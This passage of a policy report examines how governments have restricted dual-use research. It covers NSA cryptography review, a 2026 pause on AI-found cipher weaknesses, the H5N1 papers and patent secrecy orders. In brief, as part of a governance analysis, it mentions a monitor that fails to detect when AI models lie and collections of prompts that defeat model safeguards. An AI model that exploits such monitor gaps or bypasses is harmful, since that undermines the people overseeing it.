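Inman told the journal *Science* in 1978 that he wanted powers over cryptography like those the Energy Department had over atomic research. He found little support for such a law and sought an agreement with the universities instead. The American Council on Education convened a study group that included Davida, Hellman and the NSA's general counsel. In February 1981 the group recommended a trial of voluntary pre-publication review. Authors would send their papers on cryptography to the NSA, which would explain any objection as far as secrecy allowed, and an advisory committee would consider disputes. Authors could still publish whatever the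 outcome. Davida, the only member to dissent, thought such restraints would damage research that protected everyone's privacy.

The scheme did less damage than Davida feared, but it gave the NSA little control. Researchers sent in dozens of papers during the early years, and the agency asked for changes to only a few. Meanwhile the field gained its own international conferences, where foreign speakers had no reason to consult an American agency.

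In 1989 the NSA failed to keep a cryptography paper secret. Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose work Hellman had presented in 1977, had designed new ciphers at Xerox. The company sent his paper to the NSA, which asked Xerox not to publish it. Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. But someone with a copy passed it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on an internet discussion group. The government took no action against him.

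### The Corson report

In January 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, told a meeting of scientists that researchers in other fields, including computing, should accept similar reviews or risk harsher laws. That August, Defense Department officials objected to an optics conference in San Diego, and authors withdrew about 100 unclassified papers. By then the department and the NSF had asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the issue. Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, chaired the panel.

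The panel accepted that the Soviet Union had acquired a lot of American technology, but concluded that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little to this. It recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless the work met four conditions at once. The table gives rough judgements of how these conditions apply to an AI-discovered weakness in a cipher and to the honesty method from the opening example.

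| The Corson panel's condition | Weakness in a cipher | Honesty method |
|---|---|---|
| The field moves fast, and results soon reach practical use | Yes | Yes |
| The work has direct military uses, or is dual-use and concerns how something is made | Yes | Probably, since it is a way of making better AI agents |
| A rival (then the Soviet Union) would soon gain a significant military benefit | Yes, until its targets change their ciphers | Uncertain |
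| The United States is the only source, or other sources guard the knowledge as well | Doubtful | No, since any good laboratory might find it |

The honesty method does not meet the last condition, so the panel would have let the team publish. Even when work met all four conditions, the panel thought limits short of classification would often be enough. An author would send the manuscript to the journal and the government sponsor at the same time. The sponsor would have 60 days to ask for changes, but the university would keep the right to publish.

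### NSDD-189

According to LSU Health Sciences Center, several university presidents argued that classification was the best way to protect information that really needed protection. Classification has written procedures, and a university can turn down classified work before it starts. The government agreed and adopted National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) on 21 September 1985 (White House, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, 1985).

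Under the directive, "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". Where national security requires control over information from federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories, that control is to be exercised through classification. Each agency must decide before making an award whether classification is appropriate, and must review its grants periodically. Nobody may restrict the conduct or reporting of such research if it is unclassified, except under an applicable statute.

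The directive does not let agencies impose anything milder than classification. If the team with the honesty method had a US federal grant, the funding agency could classify the work or leave it unrestricted. It could ask for a three-month delay, but could require one only if a law, such as the export rules, gave it the power. Officials therefore have to think hard before they restrict anything, but the rule works poorly for a result that needs only a short delay.

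Many scientists were pleased. The *Physics Today* article *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* called the directive a milestone. A more sceptical article, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, found a loophole in the directive's wording and in the accompanying memorandum to Cabinet officers. The exception for statutes is large because it leaves export controls and patent secrecy in place.

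The definition of fundamental research could also cause problems for AI research. It covers basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, and excludes proprietary research and industrial development. AI companies now keep many of their training methods secret. An official could argue that research on training methods is no longer ordinarily shared, although a university project that has always published its results would have a good counterargument.

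The policy set out in NSDD-189 has lasted. In a later memorandum to the military departments, published in AAU's *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*, the Defense Department confirmed that the policy applied to research done under contract. But it protects only federally funded work, so it did not protect the AI companies that began to find weaknesses in ciphers through research they funded themselves.

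### The pause of 2026

AI companies were still publishing findings about cryptographic weaknesses in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how researchers used Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's models, to find better attacks on a new digital signature scheme and on a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher. Neither result affected any system in use.

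Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google were already telling the NSA and CAISI in private that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The companies had not broken encryption in general, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause.

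Accounts differ on which companies paused and when. VandeHei thought it unclear whether all of them had. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reports that two unnamed people told Reuters all three had paused. One of them said that Anthropic had been on hold since October, and both said that Google's work had practically stopped in November. In *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, Wheatley (2026) puts OpenAI's pause in November too, but dates the order to halt to the week of the agency's public warning in December. An order in December is hard to reconcile with a pause in October, unless the NSA had asked more than once.

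The research may not have stopped entirely. According to Faisal (2026), *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the NSA also asked the two companies to limit any further research to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. At the time, neither the NSA nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied the request.

On 2 December the NSA (2026) publicly told the operators of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, ciphers designed to withstand future quantum computers. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some ciphers in use, but did not name the ciphers. On the same day the NSA and two other US cyber offices said in a joint statement that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". VandeHei reports that the NSA's warning came sooner than even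 the companies had expected.

The mixture of urgency and reassurance confused people. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert and critic of the NSA, writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that academic cryptographers mostly stayed silent and that those who knew the details had apparently promised secrecy. He adds that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian cryptography standards, waited until late on 3 December to comment and named no ciphers either. Outsiders were left to guess. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, lost more than 20% of its value, as Wheatley reports. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, quote an American official who told people not to hoard food.

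On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and said that the new post-quantum standards did not share the weaknesses. They also promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

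The statement includes an argument against a pause, although it does not mention one. It cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who advises the UK Alignment Project, for the view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

### Clearances and first sight of findings

The NSA was also considering permanent rules, according to Reuters's sources, as reported in Geo News. People in the AI industry would need a US security clearance for sensitive work on cryptography. The agency would see any significant code-breaking result first, and companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in ciphers. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. Governments often require clearances for private employees on secret state projects, but rarely for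 theoretical science. If the rules took effect, they would be the strictest American controls on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the use and export of many encryption programs.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the government's right to decide how companies do such work and "who sees what when". The best argument for his position is that replacing a cipher takes time. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to finish changing their own systems in the first half of 2027, and they have more money and engineers than most hospitals or water companies. The NSA warns that some devices have cryptography that is difficult or impossible to update, so their owners may have to replace the hardware. Releasing the details now would expose every organisation that is slow to replace its cipher.

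Theft is the other concern. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. The companies are responsible for their own security. A pause leaves less to steal, and clearances would reduce the number of people a foreign service could recruit.

Neither measure stops someone else from finding the same weaknesses. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," Soghoian told Reuters. The joint statement is some evidence for this, since two companies found weaknesses separately within months. It does not reveal whether they found the same ones, and both have unusually powerful models. But one of Reuters's sources said that some people put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, and that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause. If that gap applies to cryptography and Chinese laboratories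 kept working, the pause used up almost two-thirds of the lead.

Requiring clearances would also exclude many of the researchers. American AI companies employ experts from all over the world and would have to seek exemptions for them or limit the research to Americans. The government could classify some foreign cryptographers' own discoveries and forbid them to read about that work. They could then take their knowledge to an employer abroad.

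### The NSA's conflict of interest

Requiring researchers to show their findings to the NSA first would give an agency that breaks ciphers early knowledge of their weaknesses. The agency could warn the public, or it could use a weakness to read foreign messages while everyone else remained exposed. "You never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots," Soghoian said, as reported by Wheatley.

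In his own article, Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and had kept quiet to exploit them. If it had, an earlier warning would have allowed a slower and cheaper change of ciphers. Nobody without access to classified information can answer this. The US government has a process for deciding whether to disclose security flaws it discovers, but Soghoian thinks it is tilted towards secrecy and probably does not cover weaknesses in the mathematics of ciphers. He wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to take part in these decisions.

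The NSA's conduct in 2026 counts somewhat against the worst suspicions about it. Within months of hearing from the companies, it told everyone to move to ciphers that it presumably finds harder to break. It may have had little choice, because private companies already knew of the weaknesses and could have made them public. A rule that let the agency see findings first and decide who else might know would remove that pressure.

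The conflict of interest was also different in the 1970s, when Davida, Nicolai and Hellman were publishing ways to protect information and suppressing their work would have left the public less secure. In 2026 the secret was how to attack ciphers the public depends on. Even an agency that wanted only to protect people might have withheld those details for a while, so secrecy about the attacks is easier to defend than the 1978 orders. The proposed clearances are harder to justify because they would apply to all sensitive research on ciphers, including work to strengthen them.

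### Why companies complied

The NSA relied on cooperation in 2026, as it had in 1981, and this time it seems to have worked better. Only a few companies have AI models strong enough to find such weaknesses, so the agency could reach most of the important American researchers with a few requests, much as Gregory Breit's committee could in 1940. The companies also had reasons to stay on good terms with the administration. VandeHei reports that the government had already rejected or pulled back several AI models and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

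Public alignment research looks more like cryptography in 1981. Many separate university teams do it, and academics who depend on publications have less reason than a large company to please a security agency. A voluntary review could still catch some risky papers, but only if researchers recognised the risk and were willing to wait, and one unwilling co-author could defeat it.

### Delay without a repair

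Because a broken cipher can be replaced, keeping an attack secret can protect users until the replacement is finished. Suppose it takes seven months to replace a weak cipher everywhere. If researchers publish the attack at once, criminals have seven months to use it. If the researchers keep it secret and a criminal group discovers it after five months, the danger lasts only two months. If nobody discovers it within seven months, the researchers can publish with little harm. The main exception is old messages, because a new cipher does not protect data copied before the change. The NSA says that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later.

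A capability gain can't be repaired in this way. If the team with the honesty method waits seven months, the method will still make AI agents just as much better at long tasks. The delay could help against misuse by giving hospitals time to strengthen their networks against agents in general, though they could not install a fix that made this method harmless. For people who worry about rivals or about faster progress everywhere, a delay only postpones the same gain. That may be worth something if governments use the time to prepare, but waiting will not make the method safe to release.

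Secrecy also does more harm in alignment than in cryptography. The NSA could tell organisations to change their ciphers without explaining the attack, because safer standards were ready. But a developer cannot make its models honest without knowing the method, and the method is what spills over into capabilities.

Some alignment results resemble broken ciphers. If a publicly funded team discovers that a widely used monitor fails to detect when models lie, it can warn the developers, give them a few months to fix the monitor and then publish. The same approach works for a new way to bypass the safeguards of a model that a company runs on its own computers, but not for an open model, because nobody can recall the copies.

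## The H5N1 bird flu papers

In 2011 US officials asked two scientific journals to print findings on H5N1 bird flu without the methods, which the officials planned to give to vetted readers. The full information could help someone start a pandemic, but laboratories around the world might also need it. Researchers who find a flaw in a monitor for AI systems, by contrast, can warn a few developers privately. The officials' plan failed in little more than three months. Since then, US policy on dangerous biology has come to rely less on restricting publication and more on deciding which research the government will fund.

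### Two studies of one virus

H5N1 is a type of influenza that spreads easily among birds. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. Nearly all had caught it from poultry, because the virus rarely passes from person to person. Nobody knew whether it could evolve to spread easily between people. The answer would help governments decide whether to spend money on H5N1 vaccines or on other threats.

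The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded two teams to study whether H5N1 could become able to spread between mammals, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Each team produced a form of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a stand-in for people. The results suggested that H5N1 could adapt to mammals in nature. Both laboratories now held such viruses, and two manuscripts explained how to make them.

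Some scientists feared an accidental release, while others feared that a government or a terrorist group would copy the work. "The worst-case scenarios here are just enormous," Paul Keim, who chaired the US government's biosecurity advisers, said in Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*. H5N1 had killed a much larger share of its confirmed cases than the 1918 pandemic virus killed of the people it infected, but this comparison probably overstates the danger, since mild cases of H5N1 can go uncounted. Early accounts also made Fouchier's virus sound deadlier than it was. According to CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012), the editor of *Science* later stressed that it had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air.

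### From redaction to publication

Keim's committee was the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) created it in 2005 on the advice of a National Academies panel, according to NTI's *Between Publishing and Perishing*. The board could advise the government but could not stop anyone from publishing.

Fouchier had sent his paper to the American journal *Science* and Kawaoka his to the British journal *Nature*. The board reviewed both in October 2011 and voted unanimously against full publication. It wanted the journals to print the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In an article explaining their reasons, reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), board members called the advice unprecedented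 in the life sciences and compared their situation with that of the nuclear physicists of the 1940s. HHS accepted the advice in December and passed it to the authors and editors as a request. Fouchier's team disagreed but sent *Science* a revised version, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*.

On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced that they would stop this kind of experiment for 60 days. The pause lasted a year.

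In February the WHO brought 22 people to Geneva, where they read the full and shortened papers under tight security. The group preferred full publication, after a review of laboratory safety and an effort to explain the research to the public. It agreed that redaction was not workable for these two papers. CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reports that Keim and Anthony Fauci, whose NIH institute had funded the research, did not support full publication. Both authors and many flu specialists attended the meeting, so the people most likely to use the data were well represented.

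HHS then asked the board to review the papers again. On 29 and 30 March its members read revised manuscripts, questioned the authors, saw unpublished data on the spread of the virus and received a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out the disagreement. The majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone do harm in the near term, the data could improve the monitoring of viruses in birds and people, and secrecy would damage international cooperation. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would help an attacker immediately, and existing monitoring was too weak for the data to be of much use. The 18 voting members split 12 to 6 on a largely technical question, although they had all read the same manuscript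 and heard the same briefing.

Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, complained to NIH that the process had been flawed and the agenda tilted towards publication. Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* covered the accusation, and NIH answered it in a letter. Osterholm directs CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota centre whose news service reported much of this affair. NIH and the health secretary accepted the board's new advice on 20 April, and *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May.

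The Dutch government was using export-control law to stop Fouchier from sending his revised paper to *Science*, according to CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012). It considered emailing the manuscript to America an export of controlled technology. Fouchier argued that the European rules exempted basic scientific research, but he applied for a licence under protest. He received it within days, and *Science* published the paper in June. Erasmus Medical Center went to court over whether he had needed a licence. A district court sided with the government in 2013, and an appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without settling whether the exemption applied.

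The United States had paid for Fouchier's research but could only ask him to leave details out of his paper, while the Netherlands, where he worked, could threaten him with prosecution. Because a fund like the UK Alignment Project supports researchers abroad, a foreign government could have more legal power than Britain over a grantee's paper.

### Why redaction failed

The board had advised withholding the methods before a system existed for sharing them with selected scientists. Someone would have had to decide which scientists qualified, store the material, deliver it safely across borders and punish anyone who passed it on. The WHO group saw no way to arrange this quickly, and HHS eventually agreed that it was infeasible for the two papers.

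Secrecy could also have reduced the supply of viruses to study. Under a 2011 WHO agreement, countries share flu samples and receive some of the benefits of research on them. Poorer countries with outbreaks had fought for years to get this agreement, and they might have stopped sending samples if the results went only to a list of approved readers drawn up in Washington.

American law created further obstacles. Under freedom-of-information law, other people could have requested the withheld details from any agency that held them, unless an exemption applied or the government classified them. Export controls could also apply. The Congressional Research Service explains that fundamental research is normally exempt from these controls, but it can lose the exemption if the government requires a security review before publication. An American laboratory might then need a licence to discuss any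 part of the project with a foreign student, even if the review was meant to protect only a few paragraphs.

The review also came too late. NIH did not know how sensitive the results were until the authors submitted their papers. According to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* (2012), Fouchier had already described his findings at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and many flu researchers had seen the manuscripts by February 2012. Some participants in the Geneva meeting said that competent scientists could work out what the journals had removed, because neither team had used new methods.

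These failures are stronger evidence against improvised redaction than against restricted access in general. In March 2012 the board still urged the government to build a permanent system for sharing sensitive results, because it expected more dangerous papers soon. The journal *Science* supported an international system, but the editors of *Nature* said they would not consider redacting key details or limiting a paper to selected readers in future.

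### From reviewing papers to stopping projects

The day before the board finished its second review, the White House issued a policy meant to catch such cases earlier. Agencies had to check the research they funded for seven kinds of experiment on 15 pathogens and toxins. If a project raised concern, the agency and the researchers would agree on precautions, and these could cover how to communicate the results. As a last resort, the agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the work or stop funding it.

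NIH reviewed its projects and found 785 that used a listed pathogen or toxin. It judged ten to be of concern, seven of which involved influenza. Reviewers who see so many harmless projects may start to expect the next one to be harmless too. The list also had gaps. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mice as pests unexpectedly made a mouse virus more dangerous, and the Congressional Research Service doubted that the new policy would have identified their project.

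Later measures relied increasingly on control over funding:

| Date | Measure | Research covered | Main form of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Dual-use research policy | Seven kinds of experiment on 15 pathogens and toxins | Agencies review their own projects |
| October 2014 | Funding pause | Certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | No new federal money |
| December 2017 | HHS review framework | Work likely to create or enhance a potential pandemic pathogen | A committee reviews proposals before HHS funds them |
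| May 2024 | Combined policy, in force from May 2025 | A broader range of pathogens and experiments | Researchers and universities screen first, then agencies |
| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | "Dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen more harmful | Suspension of projects, and an order to write new rules |
| July 2026 | Policy for stopping high-risk research | Any biological agent, if the consequences could be serious | Funding ban, with outside review of borderline projects |

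The 2014 pause followed a series of accidents in government laboratories. It halted 21 projects, though NIH later exempted ten of them. Under the 2017 framework, HHS approved further flu work by Fouchier and Kawaoka but did not announce it, and the public learned of it from journalists. President Trump signed the executive order the day before the 2024 policy took effect and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy, but they took more than 14 months.

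The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) drops the list of pathogens. Researchers must state in writing whether a proposal is prohibited or might be. A single independent body reviews the borderline cases, normally within 90 days, and can audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers say a project raises no concern. If work turns out to be prohibited after it has begun, the lead researcher must stop and tell the funder within 24 hours. Failure to report it can lead to the loss of federal life-science funding for up to five years.

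The policy places much weaker demands on publishers. Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures, and editors "could consider" stricter review of a worrying manuscript. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), an official summary, adds that the government does not intend to impede publication. But funders now make part of the publication decision. An information hazard is one of the harms that can make an experiment prohibited, and a funded project's safety plan can require the team to warn a journal before submitting a paper.

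Even some scientists who had wanted tighter rules were unhappy with the new policy. In 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch says that the vague wording could make the policy either too lax or too strict. The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall says that it will scare people away from all research on infectious disease. The same report says that 40 projects suspended in 2025 are still on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Most of these projects do not look like successors to the H5N1 experiments.

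As of early December 2026, the policy's deadlines for creating the review body (18 October) and issuing guidance to universities (17 November) have passed. Universities have until mid-January to set up their own committees. The 2025 suspensions continue until the guidance and the review process are both in place.

### A working system of tiered access

A later case in biology came closer to what the board had wanted. Companies that make synthetic DNA use software to check orders for dangerous sequences. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025 by Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues, reported that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that the software often missed them. The Microsoft-led team worked entirely on computers and spent months helping the software's makers improve it before publishing.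 The improved software still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work.

The paper describes the weakness and the repair, but the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and code. Its experts sort the material into tiers by risk. Applicants give their name, employer and purpose, and must sign an agreement before receiving anything. Microsoft gave the organisation money to keep the system running, and the arrangement allows for releasing material once it is no longer dangerous.

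Most of the obstacles of 2012 were absent. The researchers planned the restrictions before publication, so no conference audience had already seen the data. American freedom-of-information law does not cover a private organisation in Switzerland. A fairly small group of screening specialists most needed the details, whereas H5N1 monitoring involved health services in many countries. A public alignment programme could pay a similar organisation to hold its data, although any copies in a ministry's own files would remain open to information requests.

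The same arrangement would suit a collection of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, since its main users would be the people repairing those safeguards. It would suit the honesty method from the opening example much less, because that method's main users would be AI developers.

### What a reviewer of AI papers would have to judge

The NSABB's members disagreed even though they had a fairly specific question to answer, which was whether the manuscript could help someone make a virus that spreads between people and kills many of them. A board that reviewed the honesty method would have to estimate how much it improves performance on long tasks in models larger than the university can afford to train, how soon another laboratory would find it, and how much damage better agents would do. It would then have to weigh all this against the benefit of more honest models. A list of dangerous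 methods, similar to the lists of dangerous pathogens, would not help the board, because the same training method can be trivial on a small model and valuable on a large one.

The Congressional Research Service noted that making the H5N1 viruses would take further knowledge and skill even with the methods in print. The US government also licenses access to many dangerous pathogens, so restricting publication is not the only way to prevent misuse. By contrast, an AI company, or a criminal with a small open model, can try a published training method within days. A mistaken decision to publish is therefore harder to correct in AI, although most AI results could do far less harm than a pandemic virus.

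NIH had funded both flu studies, and the two journals were willing to delay publication. Alignment research, by contrast, has many funders, including AI companies, and a researcher who dislikes one funder's conditions can often look for another. Conference organisers see papers too late to act as gatekeepers. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, received more than 21,000 submissions in 2025, many of them already online as preprints. Preprint servers check papers for obvious problems and usually post them within a few days. A researcher whose paper was rejected by a server could still post it on a personal website.

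The H5N1 review took about eight months from the board's first assessment to the publication of Fouchier's paper. That delay was tolerable for a virus that had worried health officials since 1997. At the rate given in the RAND study of algorithmic secrets, better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given AI result in roughly eight months. A company might have discovered, used and replaced a method by the time a review board voted on publishing it.

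Research outside public funding is the largest gap. The Congressional Research Service calculated that the federal government paid for about 53% of basic research in the United States and 39% of applied research, so even complete review of federal projects would have missed much of the research. Under the 2026 policy, a university that receives federal life-science money must also look for risky work funded by others and report it, but the government says it needs a new law to stop such work everywhere. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the same gap in the rules on synthetic DNA. The gap would be wider in AI, because private companies train nearly all of the most capable models.

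### Proposals to review AI research

Calls for a similar review of AI papers predate ChatGPT. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by Miles Brundage and colleagues, recommended that researchers explore risk assessment before publication in areas of special concern, and ways to limit access to some results. It named biology and computer security as fields to learn from.

OpenAI tried something similar in February 2019, when it announced its language model GPT-2 but withheld the largest version for fear that people would use it to produce spam and false news. Critics accused the company of exaggerating the danger and of shutting out academics who could have tested its claims. That August two recent graduates released their own copy, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 in computing to reproduce. OpenAI published the full model in November and said it had seen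 no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave outside researchers some time to study how well people could detect the model's writing, but the graduates' copy showed that a small team can undo such a restriction when the method is already public and only the trained model is withheld.

In 2020, NeurIPS began asking authors for a statement of their work's wider effects. The organisers sent 13 of that year's almost 9,500 submissions to ethics reviewers and rejected four on ethical grounds. A year later they replaced the statement with a checklist. Conference reviewers are unpaid and have a few weeks to read several papers each. They receive no classified briefings, and most know little about crime or foreign intelligence. They can catch research that plainly mistreats people, but few could judge whether a training method would help an attacker.

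Supporters of review can answer that a small specialist panel would do better if it saw only a few papers, but someone would first have to select them. In the voluntary review of cryptography that began in 1981, authors chose which of their own papers to submit, and in AI the authors would often be the only people who knew that a result had a second use. A compulsory system could also bring American projects under export controls, as described above, which would be a serious problem for an alignment group that recruits from all over the world.

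Review at the funding stage avoids some of these difficulties. Michael Bernstein and colleagues described a trial at Stanford University in *Ethics and society review* (2021). Researchers seeking money from a university AI programme had to write a statement on the possible harms of their project and discuss it with a panel before they were funded. The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. In a survey afterwards, all the researchers who replied were willing to go through the process again, and 58% said it had influenced their project's design. These are opinions from people who had just received grants, so they are weak evidence that the review prevented any harm, but they do suggest that researchers will accept questions at this stage.

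A panel of this kind would have approved the honesty project, because nothing in its proposal suggested better performance on long tasks. It could still have required the team, as a condition of the grant, to measure that performance at agreed intervals and tell its funder about any large improvement before telling anyone else. The American biology policy similarly requires researchers to report unexpected results, but it also requires them to stop work. For the honesty team, reporting and then waiting two weeks would probably give someone else enough time to assess the risk before a preprint appears.

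## Patents, secrecy orders and licences

A funder cannot screen a proposal for a second use that nobody expects. Once the research produces an unexpected result, patent law gives the university and the government some control over who may use it and, occasionally, over its disclosure.

Suppose a team at an American university has a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF) to detect deception in language models. It builds a probe that reads a model's activations and flags most lies. When the team uses the probe's output as a reward during training, models learn unrelated tasks with a third less compute. The researchers want to post a preprint, but the university's licensing office wants a patent.

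### Who owns the method

Before 1980 the federal government usually kept the inventions it paid for, and companies took up few of them. The Bayh-Dole Act of that year lets universities, other non-profits and small businesses own what they invent with federal money. The Supreme Court held in *Stanford v. Roche* (2011) that an invention still belongs first to its inventor, so the university needs a written assignment from each member of the team.

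Under the standard grant clause, the university must report the method to the NSF within two months of the researchers disclosing it to the university in writing. It then normally has two years to claim title and another year to file for a patent, or less if the team has already published. The report must mention any paper the team has submitted, but the clause gives the NSF no power to delay the paper. The patent must also acknowledge the federal funding. *FedInvent DOD 2025 Analysis* found 51 cases linked to Defense Department contracts in which the owner forgot to do this.

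In return, the government gets a free, permanent, non-exclusive licence to use the method anywhere in the world, or to have others use it on its behalf. CAISI could run the detector on a company's model without paying. The Defense Department could also hire a contractor to train military models with the method, and the university could not object. But the licence does not cover a company's own commercial use, so the government cannot use it to give the method to every developer.

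An agency can also "march in" and make the owner, or a company with an exclusive licence, license the invention to someone else on reasonable terms. It can do this only if the owner is not putting the invention to use, health or safety needs are unmet, the owner is not meeting federal requirements for public use, or a licensee has broken the rule on manufacturing in the United States. In the Act's first four decades, agencies rejected every march-in petition, most of which were about drug prices. In August 2025 the Commerce Department told Harvard it was starting the march-in process against the university's patents.

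If an AI company bought exclusive rights to the detector and didn't use it, the NSF might use the safety ground to open it to the company's rivals, but could not make them adopt it. The Act also contains no march-in power to take a method away from a company that uses it only to build stronger models.

An agency that wants tighter control has to act before the research begins. In "exceptional circumstances" it can restrict the university's right to title, or keep title itself, if that would better serve the purposes of the Act. One of those purposes is to protect the public against "nonuse or unreasonable use of inventions", which might cover a training method that could be misused. The agency must justify its decision in writing to the Commerce Department, and the university can appeal. The Energy Department used this power in 2021 to demand more American manufacturing from the projects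 it funded. But the restriction has to be in the funding agreement, and the team's proposal mentioned only detection.

Bayh-Dole covers inventions, while copyright protects the team's code. Federal grant rules generally leave the copyright with the university too, but let the government publish the code for federal purposes. On paper, the NSF therefore has more ways to spread the method than to restrict it, much as DSIT does with its British grantees.

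### How a secrecy order works

Filing for a patent gives the US government stronger control over a method, because it can then order the applicant to keep the method secret. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made this wartime power permanent, and the Patent Office used it to impose secrecy orders on Davida and Nicolai in 1978.

Patent Office staff screen every application, including the cheap provisional ones that universities file to secure an early date. A former commissioner, cited in IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025), estimated that a few dozen of the office's roughly 10,000 staff work on invention secrecy. They use a classified list of sensitive technologies. The 1971 edition, the latest whose contents are public, included chemical weapons but also solar generators and inflatable boats (Nestor, *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially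 Obsolete*, 2026). Officials released a 2009 edition with everything but the broad headings blacked out, so an inventor cannot find out whether AI training methods are on the list.

The legal test for a secrecy order depends on whether the government has a "property interest" in the invention. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, if it has none, the Commissioner of Patents shows the application to the defence agencies when the commissioner thinks disclosure "might" harm national security. If one of the agencies concludes that disclosure "would" do harm, the commissioner must issue an order. If the government does have a property interest, the head of the interested agency only has to think that disclosure might do harm. The chapter does not define "property interest", but Bayh-Dole, elsewhere in the Code, describes a non-exclusive licence as a kind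 of interest. Officials could therefore argue that the lower standard applies to the detector and to every other invention made on a federal grant.

USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2025) lists three types of secrecy order. The mildest controls exports and lets the owner file in certain friendly countries. The second requires the owner to treat classified details in the application like other classified material. The third, a general order, covers all other cases, including those from agencies outside the Defense Department.

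An order lasts a year, and the commissioner must renew it whenever the agency that requested it says the national interest still requires secrecy. Orders issued or in effect during a war or a declared national emergency remain in force until some months after it ends. The emergency President Truman declared in 1950 kept orders in force until 1979. Security-cleared examiners continue to assess the application, but the USPTO will not grant the patent. The owner can petition for release, but the USPTO forwards the petition to the defence agency for a decision. The USPTO expects about five such petitions a year. The owner can also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

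Anyone who knowingly discloses an invention under a secrecy order faces up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, according to the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*. The owner can also lose the patent and any claim to compensation. For an invention made in the United States, the owner must wait six months after the American filing before filing abroad, or get a licence first. Anyone who wilfully files abroad sooner without a licence faces the same criminal penalties.

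The figures below come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, except for the last row, which comes from Breaking Silence's *The Patent That Disappeared* (2026), a self-published account that credits the Federation. The total in that row is consistent with the previous year's if the patent office lifted 30 orders.

| Fiscal year (ends 30 September) | Orders in force at year's end | New orders | New orders on private inventors |
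|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 |
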